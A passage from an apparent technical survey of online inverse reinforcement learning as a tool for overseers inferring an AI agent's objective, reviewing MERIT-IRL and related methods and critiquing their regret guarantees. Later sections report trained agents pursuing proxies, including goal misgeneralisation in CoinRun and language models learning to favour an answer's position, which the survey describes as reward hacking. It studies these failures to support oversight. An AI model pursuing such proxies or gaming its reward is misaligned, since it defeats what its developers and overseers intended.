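where Z adds up exp(−cost) over all the trajectories the system could have produced. The observer estimates Z by simulating a policy that does well under the current cost function. The logarithm of a sum doesn't split into one term per observation, so each new observation would require going back over the old ones.

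Ghanem and colleagues replace this objective with an upper bound that does split. The logarithm of an average is always at least the average of the logarithms, and a reversed form of Jensen's inequality limits the difference to a constant. Dropping everything that doesn't depend on the network's parameters θ leaves

Σᵢ [ cost of observed sample i − cost of simulated sample i ].

The observer lowers the cost of what the system did and raises the cost of what its own simulated policy did. The bound requires costs to stay within fixed limits and the simulated policy's sampling density to be bounded and never zero. The bound can be loose. With uniform sampling and costs that range over 10 units, the constant is about 8.6, so one cost function may do better than another on the bound but fit the behaviour worse by the original measure. Ghanem and colleagues acknowledge that the bound's tightness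 depends on these choices, and rely on their experiments to show that it works in practice.

After each observation the observer makes one Newton step, which uses second derivatives as well as first:

θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − Pᵢ (g_obs − g_sim)

Pᵢ = [ (Pᵢ₋₁ + Q)⁻¹ + H_obs − H_sim ]⁻¹.

The g terms are the first derivatives of the two costs with respect to θ, and the H terms are the second derivatives. The matrix P accumulates information about curvature and sets the size of each step, so the method needs no fixed learning rate. The small matrix Q stops P from shrinking to zero, which would end learning. The method is similar in structure to the Kalman filter, which Self and colleagues also used.

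Ghanem and colleagues start P at 0.01 and set Q to 0.0001. With a single parameter, the first term in the bracket is then 1/0.0101, or 99. If the second derivatives differ by 50, P falls to 1/149, or 0.0067, and a second observation like the first lowers it to 0.0051. The steps shrink as evidence about the parameter builds up. However, the difference can also be negative, and the formula does not prevent it from falling below −99, which would make P negative and turn the step in the wrong direction.

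Between observations the observer stores only θ and P, but P is large for a large network because it has one entry for every pair of parameters. The largest network in the experiments has three inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units, which gives 641 parameters and about 411,000 entries in P. A network with a million parameters would need a trillion entries. Ghanem and colleagues suggest standard approximations for larger networks but leave them to future work.

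#### Tests and results

Five of the six test tasks are standard simulated control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar). For each of these, Ghanem and colleagues trained an AI agent by reinforcement learning on a known reward, recorded 150 or 200 steps of its behaviour, and gave the observer the states but not the actions. They then measured how much true reward the observer's simulated policy earned using the learned cost function, as a fraction of what the trained agent earned. The table shows averages over all training episodes and 12 runs, so the scores reflect how quickly a method learns as well as how accurately. All the baselines are batch methods for IRL or imitation.

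| Task | Recursive Deep IRL | Best baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 0.993 ± 0.013 | 0.953 ± 0.069 |
| MountainCar | 0.68 ± 0.32 | 0.253 ± 0.19 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.496 ± 0.59 | −0.226 ± 1.27 |
| Hopper | 0.803 ± 0.11 | 0.799 ± 0.15 |

The recursive method does much better than the baselines on MountainCar and HalfCheetah, though the HalfCheetah results vary widely, and performs about the same on Hopper. The baselines updated their networks 15 times after each episode, whereas the recursive method updated after every step, which meant at least 150 times per episode. The comparison can't separate the benefit of the curvature matrix from that of more frequent updates.

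In the sixth task, a moving target tries to learn the reward function of a radar that is chasing it. The radar's true reward measures how precisely it can locate the target. When Ghanem and colleagues ran the radar on the learned reward instead, it scored an average of 925 on the true reward, compared with 423 for the best of three baselines. The target had considerable help, because its network received the displacement between radar and target, which the true reward depends on, and it simulated the radar with the same planning algorithm and settings that the radar used. The radar also did not try to hide its objective, though a real adversary might.

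The update rule works within one unfinished trajectory because it runs after each step of the observed system. But in the control experiments, the observer replayed the same recorded trajectory over many episodes. The observer matched the trained agent within a single episode only on CartPole. An overseer who needs several passes has to store the trajectory and wait longer for the result.

Ghanem and colleagues assume that the observed system acts near-optimally, with some randomness, and they trained their agents on the same reward they were trying to recover. Their experiments show that the method can work on small neural policies, which brings it closer to AI oversight than the control papers. They don't show what it would infer from an agent that had learned something other than its training reward. High scores also don't establish that the method found the true reward, because they measure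 performance only in the environment where the learning took place. The observer needs a simulator to try out its own policy, and on CartPole it simulated 2,000 possible 50-step continuations to choose each action. Building such a simulator for an agent that exchanges messages with real people would be much harder.

### Few comparison trajectories

*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) describes a method that learns from one demonstration. The "observations" in the title are the simulated trajectories used to estimate Z, and the method minimises how many it needs. It starts with small arbitrary cost weights, computes the best trajectory under them, and adjusts the weights to make the demonstration more probable than that trajectory. It then computes the best trajectory under the new weights and accepts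 the change only if the result is closer to the demonstration in cost or in features. Otherwise it cuts the step to a quarter and tries again. Simulated trajectories count for more if they are nearly as probable as the demonstration, so the method can discard old ones and often keeps only the latest.

On a simulated robot arm with seven joints, four obstacles and 37 cost features, the method needed 14 simulated trajectories, while two earlier methods used 20 and 55. Its movement had a cost 14% above the optimum under the true cost function. After Mehrdad and colleagues moved the goal and the obstacles, the learned weights produced a movement with twice the optimal cost. The true weights sent the arm into an obstacle in this new layout, but the learned weights did not. The learned behaviour was therefore safer, but this difference also showed that the method had not recovered the original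 objective.

Mehrdad and colleagues' method can't run on an unfinished trajectory because it compares complete trajectories and includes a separate cost for the final state. They leave online use to future work, whereas MERIT-IRL was designed for trajectories still under way. Mehrdad and colleagues also assume that the demonstration is optimal, and they produced theirs with the same solver that their method uses to generate the trajectories it compares with the demonstration.

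A follow-up, *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2025), gives up that convenience and fits recordings of people pointing at a bar, ten for each starting posture. A fixed set of weights reproduced the joint angles with an average error of 10.4 degrees. Letting the weights change during the movement reduced the error to 6.4 degrees with six phases and 5.6 with eight. With changing weights, the error on recordings held back from the fit was about 8 degrees. The improvement may mean that people's priorities change partway through a reach. It could also mean that their priorities stay fixed but they don't optimise as the model assumes, in which case the changing weights partly compensate for a wrong behavioural model.

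## Learning a reward before the trajectory ends

Li and Burdick's observer takes one gradient step for each action and then discards the observation. MERIT-IRL, a later method from Liu and Zhu's *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), keeps the whole trajectory so far and simulates how it might continue. It is meant for cases such as a gunman moving through a building, where rescuers can't wait for a complete trajectory because they need to work out where he is going before he gets there. Liu and Zhu present their framework as the first to learn from a trajectory still under way, although Li and Burdick's method could already do that.

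### The loss at each step

When the observed system takes action aₜ in state sₜ, the observer adds one term to its loss:

Lₜ(θ) = −γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) + (λγᵗ/2) ‖θ − θ̄‖².

The parameters θ define the candidate reward function, and π_θ is the maximum-entropy policy for that reward, with β = 1. The first part is small if the candidate makes the observed action likely. The second part penalises distance from θ̄, a prior guess that the observer has learned from related tasks, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Liu and Zhu include the penalty because a flexible reward function can easily overfit a single unfinished trajectory.

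This creates a problem with two levels. The upper problem is to find the θ with the lowest total loss. Evaluating any θ requires π_θ, and finding π_θ is the lower problem, which is a reinforcement learning problem. If the observer solved the lower problem completely for each candidate θ, the system might take its next action before the observer had finished.

### One update

MERIT-IRL therefore solves neither level completely. After each observed action, the observer does the following:

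1. It improves its policy once. It estimates the soft action-values of its current policy under its current reward function, then makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of that value.
2. It simulates the new policy from the system's starting state, which gives a trajectory entirely of its own.
3. It simulates the new policy again, this time from the system's latest state and action. It joins the result to the end of the observed record, which gives a completed trajectory.
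4. It moves θ one step, so as to raise the reward of the completed trajectory relative to its own.

The last step is θ ← θ − αₜg, where

g = Σ γⁱ∇r(own trajectory) − Σ γⁱ∇r(completed trajectory) + λ(1 − γᵗ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) · (θ − θ̄).

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∇r is the list of features, and the observer compares two discounted feature totals. The step size αₜ shrinks as 1/√(t + 1), so the reward changes more slowly over time and the policy has time to adapt to it.

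Nobody has to reset the observed system, but the observer needs a simulator that can start from whatever state the system has just reached.

### Filling in the unseen future

A simpler method would compare the two trajectories only up to the current step. Liu and Zhu call this short-sighted because it treats the latest action as if it were the final one.

Suppose a system can either prepare, which earns nothing now but leads to a reward of θ₁ one step later, or take a shortcut with an immediate reward of θ₂. The observer starts with both guesses at 0, so its own policy picks each option half the time. It then sees the system prepare. If the observer compares only the first step, it lowers θ₂ by 0.5α, because its own policy takes the shortcut half the time and the system did not. It leaves θ₁ unchanged because neither trajectory has reached that reward, so it learns only that the system avoids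 the shortcut. If it also fills in the next step, with γ = 0.9, the system's completed trajectory includes the later reward with weight 0.9, while the observer's own trajectories include it with an average weight of 0.45. The observer then also raises θ₁ by 0.45α and begins to learn what the system is preparing for.

This correction follows from the maximum-entropy model. Under that model, the log-probability of an action is its soft action-value minus the soft value V of the state. In an environment without randomness, the discounted log-likelihood of the record then reduces to

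Σ γⁱ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ) = Σ γⁱ r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γᵗ⁺¹ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(s₀),

where the sums run over the observed steps, because all the intermediate values cancel. The term V(sₜ₊₁) is what the system can still hope to earn. An observer who compares only prefixes drops it, and so follows the gradient of the wrong function. In a random environment, the two simulations still give the right gradient on average, provided the observer's policy has caught up with its reward function.

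The simulated future comes from the observer's current guess, so it adds no evidence. It only lets the observer interpret the latest action as part of a plan. Its weight falls as γᵗ⁺¹, so after a long record the update is nearly the same as ordinary IRL on a complete trajectory.

### Two regret theorems

Liu and Zhu measure the method by the observer's regret, not the observed system's. At each step t, the observer incurs the loss Lₜ(θₜ), where θₜ are the parameters it had before seeing the action. Its regret after T steps is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed θ in hindsight.

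With a neural network, finding the best θ may be intractable. Liu and Zhu therefore use local regret in the general case:

Σₜ ‖ (1/(t + 1)) Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ(θₜ) ‖²,

where the inner sum runs over all steps i up to t. This measures how steep the average past loss still is at the observer's current parameters. If it is small, the observer is near a flat point of the loss, which need not be the lowest point.

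The first theorem is that expected local regret grows no faster than √T log T. The second is that ordinary expected regret grows no faster than log T if both the true and the candidate reward functions are linear in known features. In both cases, the average regret per step falls towards zero as the record gets longer.

Both theorems assume that the reward and its gradient change smoothly with θ. They also assume ergodicity, which usually means that the effect of the starting state decays at a geometric rate under any policy. Liu and Zhu need this because successive observations depend on one another, and most earlier proofs require independent data. The assumption may fail for an agent that can delete a repository, since the effects of the deletion may never fade.

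Their formal version of the assumption is stronger than they seem to intend. It requires the distribution of states at time t to approach a long-run distribution that gives early steps more weight, using weights (1 − γ)γᵗ. In the earlier example, the system passes through A and B and then stays in C. With γ = 0.9, the weighted distribution puts only 81% of the probability on C, so the distribution of states at time t, which is eventually all on C, never approaches it. Using the ordinary long-run distribution would avoid the problem.

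Low regret, like the bounds of Arora and colleagues, concerns only how well a reward function explains the behaviour, not how close it is to the true one. In the shaping example, each action has the same probability under R as under R′, so the two have the same likelihood loss on any record. Any difference in their total loss comes from how close each is to the prior, not from evidence in the trajectory. Liu and Zhu leave identifiability to future work.

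### How much of the guarantee comes from discounting

Every term in the loss is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, an action at step 500 has a weight of about 0.007, and the first 460 steps have 99% of the total weight over an infinite trajectory. The sum therefore can't grow for long, whatever the observer does. Liu and Zhu don't discuss this, but we can use their definitions to work out how much of the two growth rates the discounting explains.

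Take an observer who ignores the trajectory and keeps the prior θ̄ for ever. The penalty then has no slope. If C is the largest possible size of ∇r, the gradient of the loss at step i is at most 2Cγⁱ/(1 − γ). Adding up all the steps gives at most 2C/(1 − γ)², no matter how long the record is. Local regret divides this total by t + 1, squares it and sums over t. Since the sum of 1/(t + 1)² never exceeds π²/6, the local regret of this observer is always less than

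6.6 C²/(1 − γ)⁴.

The bound in the first theorem is always at least 8C²(2 − γ)²/(1 − γ)⁴, the value of one of its terms alone at T = 1. So an observer who learns nothing has a better guarantee than the theorem gives MERIT-IRL, and the observer's guarantee doesn't require ergodicity.

The same happens with ordinary regret. Suppose the system has finitely many actions and the policy implied by the prior never gives an observed action a probability below 1%. Before discounting, each loss is at most log 100, or about 4.6. With γ = 0.99, the discounted losses add up to at most about 460, even over an endless record, and regret can't exceed that total. Discounting alone therefore explains the sublinear growth in both theorems. The theorems might still be informative if they showed that learning makes the constants smaller, but they don't.

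An intermediate step in the proof makes a stronger claim, that the gradient of the undiscounted average loss over the long-run distribution of behaviour shrinks towards zero on average. An observer who never learned would not satisfy this claim. However, the claim does not hold in general. It fails, for example, for a system that faces the same two options at every step and picks the first with probability 0.73. MERIT-IRL fits the discounted frequency of that choice. With γ = 0.99, this frequency is only as precise as a plain average over 199 choices, so its standard error is about 0.03 even after a million observations. A plain average over 10,000 choices would have a standard error of 0.004. The early choices fix the discounted frequency, so the error never averages out and the gradient settles at a nonzero value. The proof bounds the average error of the gradient, in which positive and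 negative errors cancel, and then wrongly treats this as a bound on the error's average size.

For an overseer, the discount matters more than the proof. If a deployed agent changes its behaviour after 1,000 steps, everything after the change carries about 0.004% of the total weight at γ = 0.99. The method is online, updating after every action, but later actions hardly affect the result. An overseer would usually want later actions to count more, since the latest behaviour is often what raises concern.

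Removing the factor γᵗ from the loss would give every action equal weight, but the intermediate values in the likelihood formula would no longer cancel. The observer would have to simulate the future from every state in the record, instead of just the first and the latest. Raising γ spreads the weight over more steps, but it also changes the model of the system, because the same γ determines how far ahead the system is assumed to plan.

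### Bounds without a discount

Stronger guarantees exist for a simpler problem, online inverse linear optimization. In each round, an agent faces a new set of options and picks the one that scores highest under a fixed, hidden list of weights. The observer guesses the weights, and its regret is how much value it would have lost, measured by the true weights, if it had used its guess to choose. All rounds count equally, so the regret of an observer that sticks with a wrong guess can keep growing indefinitely.

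In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) prove a regret bound of order d log T for d weights over T rounds, using a method whose computation per round doesn't grow as the record gets longer. In *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove that regret can stay within a constant multiple of d, however many rounds there are. Their bound also holds when the expert does not optimise, which would be valuable to an overseer because most IRL methods assume that the expert does.

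*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) lowers the dependence on d to √d and proves that this order is the best possible. The constant in its bound is 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, so with 100 weights the bound is about 21 million. Regret in one round is at most 2 in this setting, so the guarantee is trivial for roughly the first 10 million choices.

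None of these three results covers a trajectory. In all three, the agent makes separate choices, and its current choice need not affect what it can earn later. An AI agent that edits a file, however, changes the situation it will face next. Regret in these results also measures the value of choices, not the distance from the true weights. If no set of options ever forces the agent to trade one goal against another, the observer can have zero regret and still be wrong about the goals' relative importance.

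*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers sequential decisions and describes how to fit a linear reward function by having two learners play against each other, one adjusting the reward and the other the policy. If each learner's regret grows as √K over K rounds, the optimisation error shrinks as 1/√K. But K is the number of rounds of computation on the data, so we can't use this rate to tell how much a longer trajectory would help.

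### Robots, an investor and a gunman

Liu and Zhu tested MERIT-IRL on three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Walker and Hopper. Each robot tries to run at a target speed that the observer doesn't know, and its reward at each step is minus the difference between its speed and the target. The observer saw one trajectory of 1,000 steps in each of ten test tasks, which had targets between 1.5 and 2.0. The observer had learned its prior from 50 other tasks with targets between 0 and 3. The reward model was a small neural network, so the theorem for linear rewards did not apply.

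A fourth test used an artificial investor trading 30 stocks at their real prices over the 252 trading days of 2021. The investor's reward was profit minus a penalty for buying stocks whose turbulence, a measure of price swings, exceeded a personal threshold. The thresholds ranged from 45 to 50 in the ten test tasks and from 30 to 60 in the 50 tasks used for the prior.

The table shows how much true reward the observer's policy earned after the observer had seen the complete trajectory. Two of the versions compare only prefixes, and two have no prior. The "whole trajectory" column shows results for a method that used the same prior and had the complete record from the beginning.

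| Task | Prefixes, no prior | Prefixes, prior | Filled-in future, no prior | MERIT-IRL | Whole trajectory | Observed system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | −765.27 | −548.22 | −386.78 | −214.63 | −208.74 | −181.51 |
| Walker | −1349.25 | −962.42 | −891.79 | −654.77 | −648.17 | −634.17 |
| Hopper | −1112.06 | −691.03 | −669.88 | −476.72 | −455.70 | −421.74 |
| Stock trading | 72.33 | 192.49 | 256.81 | 386.70 | 390.30 | 403.15 |

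MERIT-IRL scores close to the method that had the whole trajectory on all four tasks, and the differences are small compared with the variation between test tasks (a standard deviation of 54 for MERIT-IRL on HalfCheetah). Both of its additions help. Filling in the future raises the HalfCheetah score by 334 points with the prior and 378 without it. The prior raises it by 172 points when the future is filled in and 217 when it isn't. Filling in the future also helps more than the prior on the other three tasks, though only slightly more on Hopper.

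The policy reached a score similar to the observed system's after 400 of 1,000 steps on HalfCheetah, 600 on Walker, 500 on Hopper and 140 of 252 days in the stock market. Without the prior, the HalfCheetah observer needed more than 900 steps.

These figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state which discount factor the experiments used. If it was 0.99, a common choice, the first 400 steps carried 98% of the weight, and the remaining 600 could hardly have changed the estimate. But the versions that compare prefixes still did badly after 1,000 steps, when the future they ignore would have had almost no weight at γ = 0.99, so either their early mistakes persisted or the discount factor was closer to 1.

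Some of those 400 steps may also have gone into learning to run rather than learning the target speed, because the observer improves its policy only once per observed action.

In the last experiment, the simulated gunman walks from a door to a goal in 140 steps. This is the only experiment for which Liu and Zhu show the learned reward function, which they draw as a map of the building. The goal can't be identified from the map after 40 steps, nearly can be after 60, and is located precisely after 80. By step 80, the observer's policy also reached the goal every time. However, a single destination is an unusually simple objective, and this gunman heads for it without trying to mislead anyone.

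### The other fifty tasks

MERIT-IRL learns from one trajectory of the observed system, but it also uses a lot of data about other systems. Each of the 50 related tasks is an IRL problem in the same environment as the target task, with a different reward function and its own set of demonstrations. For each task, the observer uses one demonstration for training and keeps the others, which Liu and Zhu describe as abundant, for evaluation. It fits a reward function to the training demonstration, using the penalty for leaving θ̄, and checks how well that function predicts the others. It adjusts θ̄ to make these predictions as good as possible on average. The prior is therefore more than a typical reward function, because it is chosen as a starting point from which one trajectory is likely to lead to a good estimate.

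The exact gradient for this adjustment contains a term that would require too many simulations to estimate, so Liu and Zhu leave it out. As a result, their convergence theorem for the prior includes a fixed error that more computation does not remove.

We can't tell how much of the success on HalfCheetah came from the prior and how much from observing the trajectory, because the paper doesn't include a baseline policy fully trained on the prior reward function with no observations of the target system. A robot that ran at exactly 1.5, the middle of the training range, would miss the test targets by 0.25 on average. Over 1,000 steps it would lose 250 points, ignoring the time it takes to get up to speed. MERIT-IRL lost 215 and the version without a prior lost 387.

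The prior also keeps its influence however much data arrives. Ordinary Bayesian inference counts the prior once, so enough evidence will outweigh it, but MERIT-IRL adds another penalty for leaving θ̄ with each new observation, so the balance between evidence and prior never changes. The system in the earlier example picks the first of two options 73% of the time, which implies a reward difference of 1 under the model. With a prior of 0 and λ = 0.1, the observer settles on about 0.68, even if it measures the 73% exactly. In general, the long-run estimate is at most 2C/λ from the prior.

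That restriction helps if the target resembles the related tasks. Liu and Zhu assume that the target's reward function comes from the same distribution as the others. In their robot and stock-market tests, the target's hidden parameter was always inside the training range, so they did not test, for example, a robot trying to run backwards.

To use the method on a deployed AI agent, an overseer would need recordings of many other agents in the same environment, with several runs from each. A developer who has trained dozens of versions of an agent might have such recordings. But the overseer would also have to assume that the deployed agent's objective comes from the same distribution as the other agents' objectives. An overseer who suspects that something went wrong in training has reason to doubt this assumption. If something did go wrong, the penalty will pull the estimate towards the objectives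 of agents that turned out normally.

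## Why trained systems break the optimal-expert assumption, and what error follows

MERIT-IRL, like almost every online method, assumes that the observed system chooses well for the reward it is pursuing. Trained systems often violate this assumption. Training may have stopped too early, or the system may be unable to represent the best policy. It may have learned to pursue a proxy that correlated with the reward during training. Or it may have no single objective across situations. These problems mislead an observer in different ways, and good performance does not guarantee that the resulting errors are small.

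### Unfinished training

For the scalar machine with a = b = 1 and a true cost of 3x² + u², the optimal gain is k = 3, and an observer who assumes an optimal controller recovers the true ratio of 3 from the formula q/r = k² − 2ak/b. If training raised the gain gradually and stopped at k = 2.5, the formula gives 6.25 − 5 = 1.25, less than half the true ratio.

If training had stopped at k = 1.5, the machine would still settle, because x′ = −0.5x. But the formula would give a ratio of 2.25 − 3 = −0.75, which would mean that being away from the target lowers the machine's cost. No ordinary cost has this form, and a controller that minimised it would do best to switch off and let x grow for ever. An observer who gets a negative ratio can therefore tell that the model is wrong, but an observer who gets 1.25 has no such sign, because that ratio looks normal.

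An observer can't detect the problem from the machine's performance either. The total true cost of returning to zero from x = 1 is (3 + k²)/(2(k − 1)).

| Gain k | True cost of returning from x = 1 | Inferred q/r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 5.25 | −0.75 |
| 2.5 | 3.08 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 3.05 | 5.25 |

With k = 2.5, the machine's true cost is less than 3% above the optimum, so its developers would have little reason to keep training it. Yet the inferred ratio is 58% too low. With k = 3.5, the true cost is slightly closer to the optimum, but the inferred ratio is 75% too high. The true cost is flat around its minimum, so a small error in the gain hardly affects performance, but it causes a percentage error about four times as large in the inferred ratio.

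Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, tested unfinished training on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. They stopped a policy's training early, and an observer who assumed a near-optimal pilot had to infer the pad's position. The error in the inferred position grew with the half-trained policy's distance from the fully trained one, but less than proportionally. Hong and colleagues used the half-trained policy to represent a person still learning the game, but because it was a trained neural policy, the result bears more directly on AI oversight than most of this literature. However, the pad's position is easier to infer than the penalty ratio q/r, because even a clumsy pilot heads for the pad, whereas inferring q/r depends on exactly how hard the controller pushes.

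### Limited representation

Even a fully trained system is suboptimal if no setting of its parameters gives the optimal policy. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies the reverse case in imitation learning, where the learner can't represent the expert's policy, and describes the usual assumption that it can as impractical. For an overseer, the observed system's limits matter instead.

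Suppose the scalar machine sometimes carries a load. It drifts with a = 1 when loaded and doesn't drift (a = 0) when unloaded. The true cost is the same in both conditions, and the optimal gains are 3 and about 1.73. But the controller has no sensor for the load and must use one gain throughout. If both conditions are equally common, the best single gain is about 2.6. An observer who can see the load calculates a ratio of 1.56 when the machine is loaded and 6.76 when it isn't. The observer would therefore conclude that the controller gives accuracy more than four times as much weight when the machine is empty, although the two ratios differ only because the controller can't detect the load. A longer record would make the observer more certain of both wrong ratios.

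Steinhardt and Evans describe a related mistake about which actions are available to an agent. An observer who wrongly believes an agent could have taken an action may infer that the agent strongly values not taking it. For example, a coding agent that never asks a colleague for help may look secretive when it has no tool for sending messages.

### A proxy that matched the reward in training

The standard example of a trained system pursuing the wrong goal comes from the game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 procedurally generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues moved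 it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new environment keeps its capabilities but pursues a different goal, and so earns little reward. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck. The proxy does not fully explain the agent's behaviour, since the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the experiment and found that spreading the training coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

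Recent work has found proxies in other trained systems. In Keys and Chests, another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earns reward for opening chests and needs a key for each. They trained it where chests were twice as common as keys and tested it where keys were twice as common as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measured this kind of behaviour by scoring trained policies on a proxy reward that was not used in training. On levels where the proxy and the true reward call for different actions, policies that earned little true reward were still capable enough to pursue the proxy. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes language models trained on questions whose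 correct answer was always A. The models learned to pursue the answer's position, even though all the training labels were correct.

How a proxy affects IRL depends on where the observer watches. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, running to the right is optimal for both "get the coin" and "reach the end". The optimal-expert assumption then holds for both, and a longer record can't separate them. An observer whose prior favours the training reward will conclude that the agent's objective is to get the coin. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent is far from optimal for the training reward but still nearly optimal for reaching the end. An observer who considers only the training reward will conclude that the agent is incompetent, but one who also considers other reward functions can find the effective objective if the features include position in the level.

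Langosco and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal test. They compare how probable a trajectory is if an agent is pursuing a reward function, averaged over many candidate functions, with how probable it is if the system only follows a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. A policy misgeneralises if it earns low reward in the new environment and the first probability is, on average, higher. They tried this on trajectories they constructed by hand in a 20-by-20 grid. The test favoured goal-seeking over the fixed rule by about 8 million to 1 for a policy that went to the goal's old position, but favoured the fixed rule for a policy that had memorised one path and wandered at random elsewhere. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition leaves "low reward" unspecified, and Langosco and colleagues accept that the calculation quickly becomes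 intractable in larger environments.

### No single stable objective

The algorithm that trained the CoinRun agent uses an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels. It predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The predictions peaked just before the agent reached the end wall. The researchers then made that wall permeable. If the actor had the same objective as the critic, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but it went straight through all 114 times it reached it. An overseer who inferred the agent's objective from the critic would have predicted the agent's behaviour wrongly every time.

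The Keys and Chests agent is even harder to sum up in one reward function. Langosco and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". It occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

An agent's objective may also depend on its training history. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents to pursue one object, or first one and then another, and measures which objects they prefer in unfamiliar environments. It models their goals as a few hidden quantities that change during training, an idea from the psychology of associative learning. On this view, an overseer who knows only the last reward an agent was trained on cannot fully explain its goals. Training can also continue after deployment. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an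 agent that kept learning in the test levels, without any reward information there, pursued the coin correctly.

If the objective changes during the record, a method that fits one reward function will return a blend. Suppose the scalar machine has a gain of 3 for half the record and 2 for the other half, and the observer fits a single gain that weights both halves equally. The two halves have ratios of 3 and 0, but the fitted gain of 2.5 gives a ratio of 1.25, which describes neither half. The observer inferred the same ratio from the undertrained controller, so it can't tell from the ratio which of the two failures occurred.

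### What the standard models tolerate

For the standard behavioural models, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives exact limits on how far a system can depart from the observer's model before the inferred reward function becomes unreliable.

Let g be the true relation between reward and behaviour, so that a system with reward function R\* follows the policy g(R\*). The observer believes the relation is f. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward function R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R\*), because R_h would have produced the observed policy if f were right. Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if R_h is always equivalent to R\*. They also require that any two reward functions that give the same policy under f are equivalent, that f and g differ, and that f can produce every policy that g produces.

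Two reward functions are equivalent in the weaker sense if they have the same optimal policies in the given environment, and in the stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order. The table shows which departures from its assumptions each model tolerates.

| Observer's model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact optimality | No departure | Not guaranteed even if the model is correct |
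| Boltzmann-rational | Any system that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition known | A wrong entropy weight only |

Assuming the Boltzmann model is therefore much safer than assuming exact optimality, but it can still lead an observer to rank actions wrongly. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and the system picks them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. No value of β makes the Boltzmann model produce these frequencies. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers that the second action is worth 0.92 less than the first and the third only 0.51 less. The observer gets the best action right but puts the other two in the wrong order.

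A system whose mistakes are random can satisfy the condition for the Boltzmann model, but a system that consistently makes the same mistake can't, because in some states it takes a worse action more often than the best one. If the objective is to reach the coin, the CoinRun agent makes this kind of mistake whenever the coin is behind it.

A wrong β does little harm because it only rescales the inferred reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point for a soft-optimal expert whose randomness differs from the level the learner assumes. The expert's loss of value, measured at the assumed level, grows at most with the square of the relative error. The bound for a 10% error is a hundredth of the bound for an expert whose β is twice the assumed value.

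A wrong discount factor is more serious. Suppose a system can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 1.5 two steps later. With γ = 0.7, the later reward is worth 0.735 to the system, so it prefers the immediate one by a margin of 0.265. An observer who knows β and the immediate reward can work out this margin from how often the system chooses each option. But if the observer assumes γ = 0.9, they will infer a later reward of only 0.91 and conclude that it is smaller than the immediate one, when it is actually 50% larger.

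Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects any behavioural model whose predictions are unchanged by potential shaping, which includes all three standard ones. If γ is wrong, a reward function inferred with any of these models may not even have the right optimal policies, unless the system's actions have no effect on what happens next. The same is true of wrong transition probabilities, for any model whose predictions don't depend on how reward is divided among an action's possible next states. These results use exact equivalence as the standard. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct γ to give similar optimal policies, but leave that case to later work. Knowing that a reward function has a special form can also help. For example, if only one transition carries any reward, γ doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

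A developer can look up the γ used in training, which was 0.999 for CoinRun, but a policy whose training was cut short may act as if γ were lower. Similarly, the relevant transition probabilities are those reflected in the system's behaviour, which may differ from the real ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats this as a separate identifiability problem, examining which actions an AI system might take when its behaviour leaves the observer uncertain about both its reward and its model of the world.

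### A plan seen too early

Steinhardt and Evans show how a wrong assumption about planning can mislead an observer day by day. In their example, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1, and finishing earns a reward R that shrinks slightly with each day of delay. A rational agent would do the task on the first day or never. Alice, like many people, waits until the last possible day.

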